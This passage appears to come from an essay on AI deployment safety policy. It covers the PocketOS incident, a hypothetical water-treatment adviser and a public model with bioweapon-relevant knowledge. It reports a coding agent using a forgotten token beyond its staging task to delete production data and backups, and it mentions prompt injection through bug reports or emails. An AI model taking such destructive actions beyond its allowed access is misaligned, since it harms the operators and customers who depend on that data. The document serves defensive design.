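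The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). However, Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company has since recovered all the data. He says Railway keeps extra copies of customers' data elsewhere in case of disasters, but an operator shouldn't count on a supplier to recover lost data.

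A suitable policy would be that nothing the agent does may permanently destroy production data. The worst loss could close the company, and nobody can undo it unless a copy survives. An attacker could cause such a loss with a prompt injection in a bug report, but at PocketOS it happened without an attacker. The agent could reach whatever its tokens allowed. A company in this position needs a guarantee, and ordinary code should enforce the policy because it can provide one.

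One method is to delay deletion. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says that Railway has now added the same delay to the API. This changes the answer to the first question, because somebody can undo the loss if they notice in time. They may not: if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on Friday evening, the delay ends at six on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that can log in to the database and overwrite its contents without deleting the volume.

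A stronger method is to copy the data every hour to a separate account that keeps older copies and that the agent has no credentials for. Even if the agent then destroyed everything it could reach, the company would lose at most an hour's work. The policy should state this limit, because hourly copies can't guarantee that no data will be lost.

This guarantee assumes that the agent has no credentials for the backup account. PocketOS wrongly made a similar assumption about its domain token. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent then can't "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes because it found an old token on the user's machine, so engineers need to find and remove such tokens.

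Three of the four approaches could easily have missed this danger. If the agent read only the company's own code, it satisfied Meta's Rule of Two. The possible loss was far too small to be covered by a frontier developer's framework, and rental software isn't on the EU's high-risk list. A hazard analysis would have started from the loss of the database and worked back to every credential that could delete it.

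Staff can make this setting more dangerous without changing the agent. PocketOS had assigned its agent a task in staging, but someone had left a powerful token in a file, which gave the agent access to production. The company could also make the setting safer by running the agent on a machine that holds only invented test data and no credentials for anything else. It would then need no guarantee against deletion, because it could easily replace anything the agent destroyed.

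### An adviser in a water-treatment plant

Emerson sells an AI assistant to operators of power and water plants. *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* describes how the assistant advises operators on the state of the system and helps them troubleshoot. Suppose a town's waterworks uses a similar adviser, which reads measurements and suggests how much chlorine to add.

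At first the adviser is read-only, and its policy is that it must not change any setting in the plant. The worst loss is that thousands of people drink unsafe water, which nobody can undo once they fall ill. A hostile government might want to cause this, or the model might do it by mistake. The waterworks therefore needs a guarantee.

The waterworks can get a guarantee by controlling the adviser's connections. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving the system lasting access to that network. The waterworks can put the adviser on a separate computer and allow data to travel only from the plant to that computer. The model then has no route to the pumps, whatever it writes. This separation costs little compared with the possible loss, so the waterworks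 should enforce it.

The adviser can still give bad advice. For example, it might invent a reading and persuade an engineer to reduce the chlorine. CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may miss safety information and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other sensors. If the engineers make these checks and the plant keeps its conventional alarms and dose limits, the waterworks can filter and monitor the advice.

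Now suppose the waterworks lets the adviser change the chlorine dose directly. The original guarantee no longer holds, and the waterworks needs a new policy: "The chlorine dose must stay within the range the engineers have set." That range might be 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre (invented figures). A conventional controller can enforce this policy, much as the clinic's code enforced a limit on methotrexate.

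The controller guarantees only the dose, and a permitted dose can still leave the water unsafe. After a storm, mud in the river may use up so much chlorine that a dose of 0.5 milligrams leaves too little to kill germs. Choosing the dose is therefore still a safety decision, and CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not" make such decisions. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

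While the adviser was read-only, an engineer made that decision, and the waterworks could filter and monitor the advice. With write access, the model would make it. No exact guarantee of safe water is available in that case, so the waterworks should remove the model's ability to make the decision. It could still let the model make small adjustments to save chemicals, while a conventional system measures the chlorine left in the treated water and takes over if there is too little. The guarantee would then depend on the chlorine sensor, so the model must not be able to recalibrate it.

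Suppliers may encourage customers to expand access gradually. EAWater's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations* (2026) reports that Xylem Vue, which sells water-management software, recommends starting with advisory systems and automating more as trust grows. It also quotes a Xylem Vue product manager as saying that agents can "at times, trigger operational actions".

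Growing trust is a weak reason to remove a limit. Suppose the adviser makes ten recommendations a day for a year and none is dangerous. The true rate of dangerous recommendations could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 3,650, or about three a year. This holds for any number of daily recommendations, because a year without failures rules out only rates above about three failures a year. A good record can justify the waterworks consulting the adviser more often, but not removing the controller.

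A new source of data can also change the answer. If the adviser starts reading maintenance reports that contractors send by email, an attacker could hide instructions in one. He could only mislead the engineers if the adviser is read-only, but if it has write access, he could choose any setting the controller permits.

The EU's AI Act could permit a language model as a safety component here, but the US agencies advise against it. The agencies' advice is safer because a conventional controller can do the job. A capability test would help little, since a weak model may be more likely than a strong one to misread a sensor.

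### A public model that could help make biological weapons

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A policy for such a model might forbid it from giving anyone meaningful help in making a weapon that could kill thousands.

The worst loss is the largest of the five, and nobody can undo it. It would almost certainly require someone who wanted to cause it, since an honest student wouldn't use dangerous information to build a weapon. The model needs no tools, because the user can carry out the instructions. The harmful product is the answer itself, so an engineer has nowhere to put a monitor, and code can't check whether an answer gives meaningful help.

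The developer therefore needs a guarantee but can't get one, so according to the table it should remove the capability, restrict access or not deploy the model. It could try to leave the relevant research out of the model's training, but a model that can search the web may find it anyway. It could also sell a less capable version to the public and reserve the full one for virologists whose identity and employer it has checked, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

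In practice, developers sell such models to the public and rely on layers of filters. They have a reasonable case, since most people who ask about biology have good motives. A company that withdrew its model might also achieve little if an attacker could use a rival's.

But the last point weakens the case for filters too. If an attacker can choose among ten models, the one with the worst protection largely determines how safe the public is. Because skilled attackers can still beat the filters, a developer that releases such a model exposes people to a risk of mass death that they never agreed to. Releasing it might still be the right decision, but the developer should publish its risk estimate and let outsiders challenge it.

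Engineers, security specialists and frontier developers would agree more about the loss in this case than in the other four, but they would disagree about the remedy. An engineer who wanted aircraft-level assurance would reject filters as the main protection, while Anthropic's framework can allow them. Such a model doesn't fit the EU's high-risk list well, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public.

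If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can never again restrict access to them. It can withdraw write access from an adviser or close a chatbot to children, but it can't retrieve a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Safeguards outside the model could make it less dangerous. If every machine that makes DNA were blocked from producing the sequences for known pathogens, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for individual machines, an attacker would find some of the model's instructions much harder to use. This wouldn't stop someone who already had a pathogen.

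### When to decide again

An operator should answer the relevant question again whenever something changes that could alter the answer.

| Change | Question to answer again |
|---|---|
| More users, more vulnerable users or larger sums of money | What is the worst loss, and can anyone undo it? |
| Text from a new source, or a newly published jailbreak | Who could cause the loss? |
| A new tool, credential or network connection | What can the model reach? |
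| An exception to a rule, or a new task that the rule doesn't cover | Can a machine check the policy? |
| A new model, an incident or an assumption that proves false | Do the assumptions hold? |

If a new answer changes whether the setting needs a guarantee or can have one, the operator should go back to the table.

An annual review would miss many of these changes, because the people who make them may not realise that they affect safety. For example, a programmer might store a token in a file to save time, or a sales manager might offer a chatbot to schools to get more customers.

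Code can also record the model's version and every tool, credential, data source and group of users when the operator approves an agent. Each time, before the agent starts, a program can compare this record with the current system and block the start if anything differs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a similar check, in which an organisation keeps a register of approved agents and regularly compares it with those running.

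The program wouldn't have saved PocketOS unless it had also searched the agent's machine for forgotten tokens. It also can't detect changes outside the operator's systems, such as a new jailbreak, so the operator should assign someone to watch for them. That person needs the authority to reduce the agent's access immediately, before anyone has established whether the change matters.
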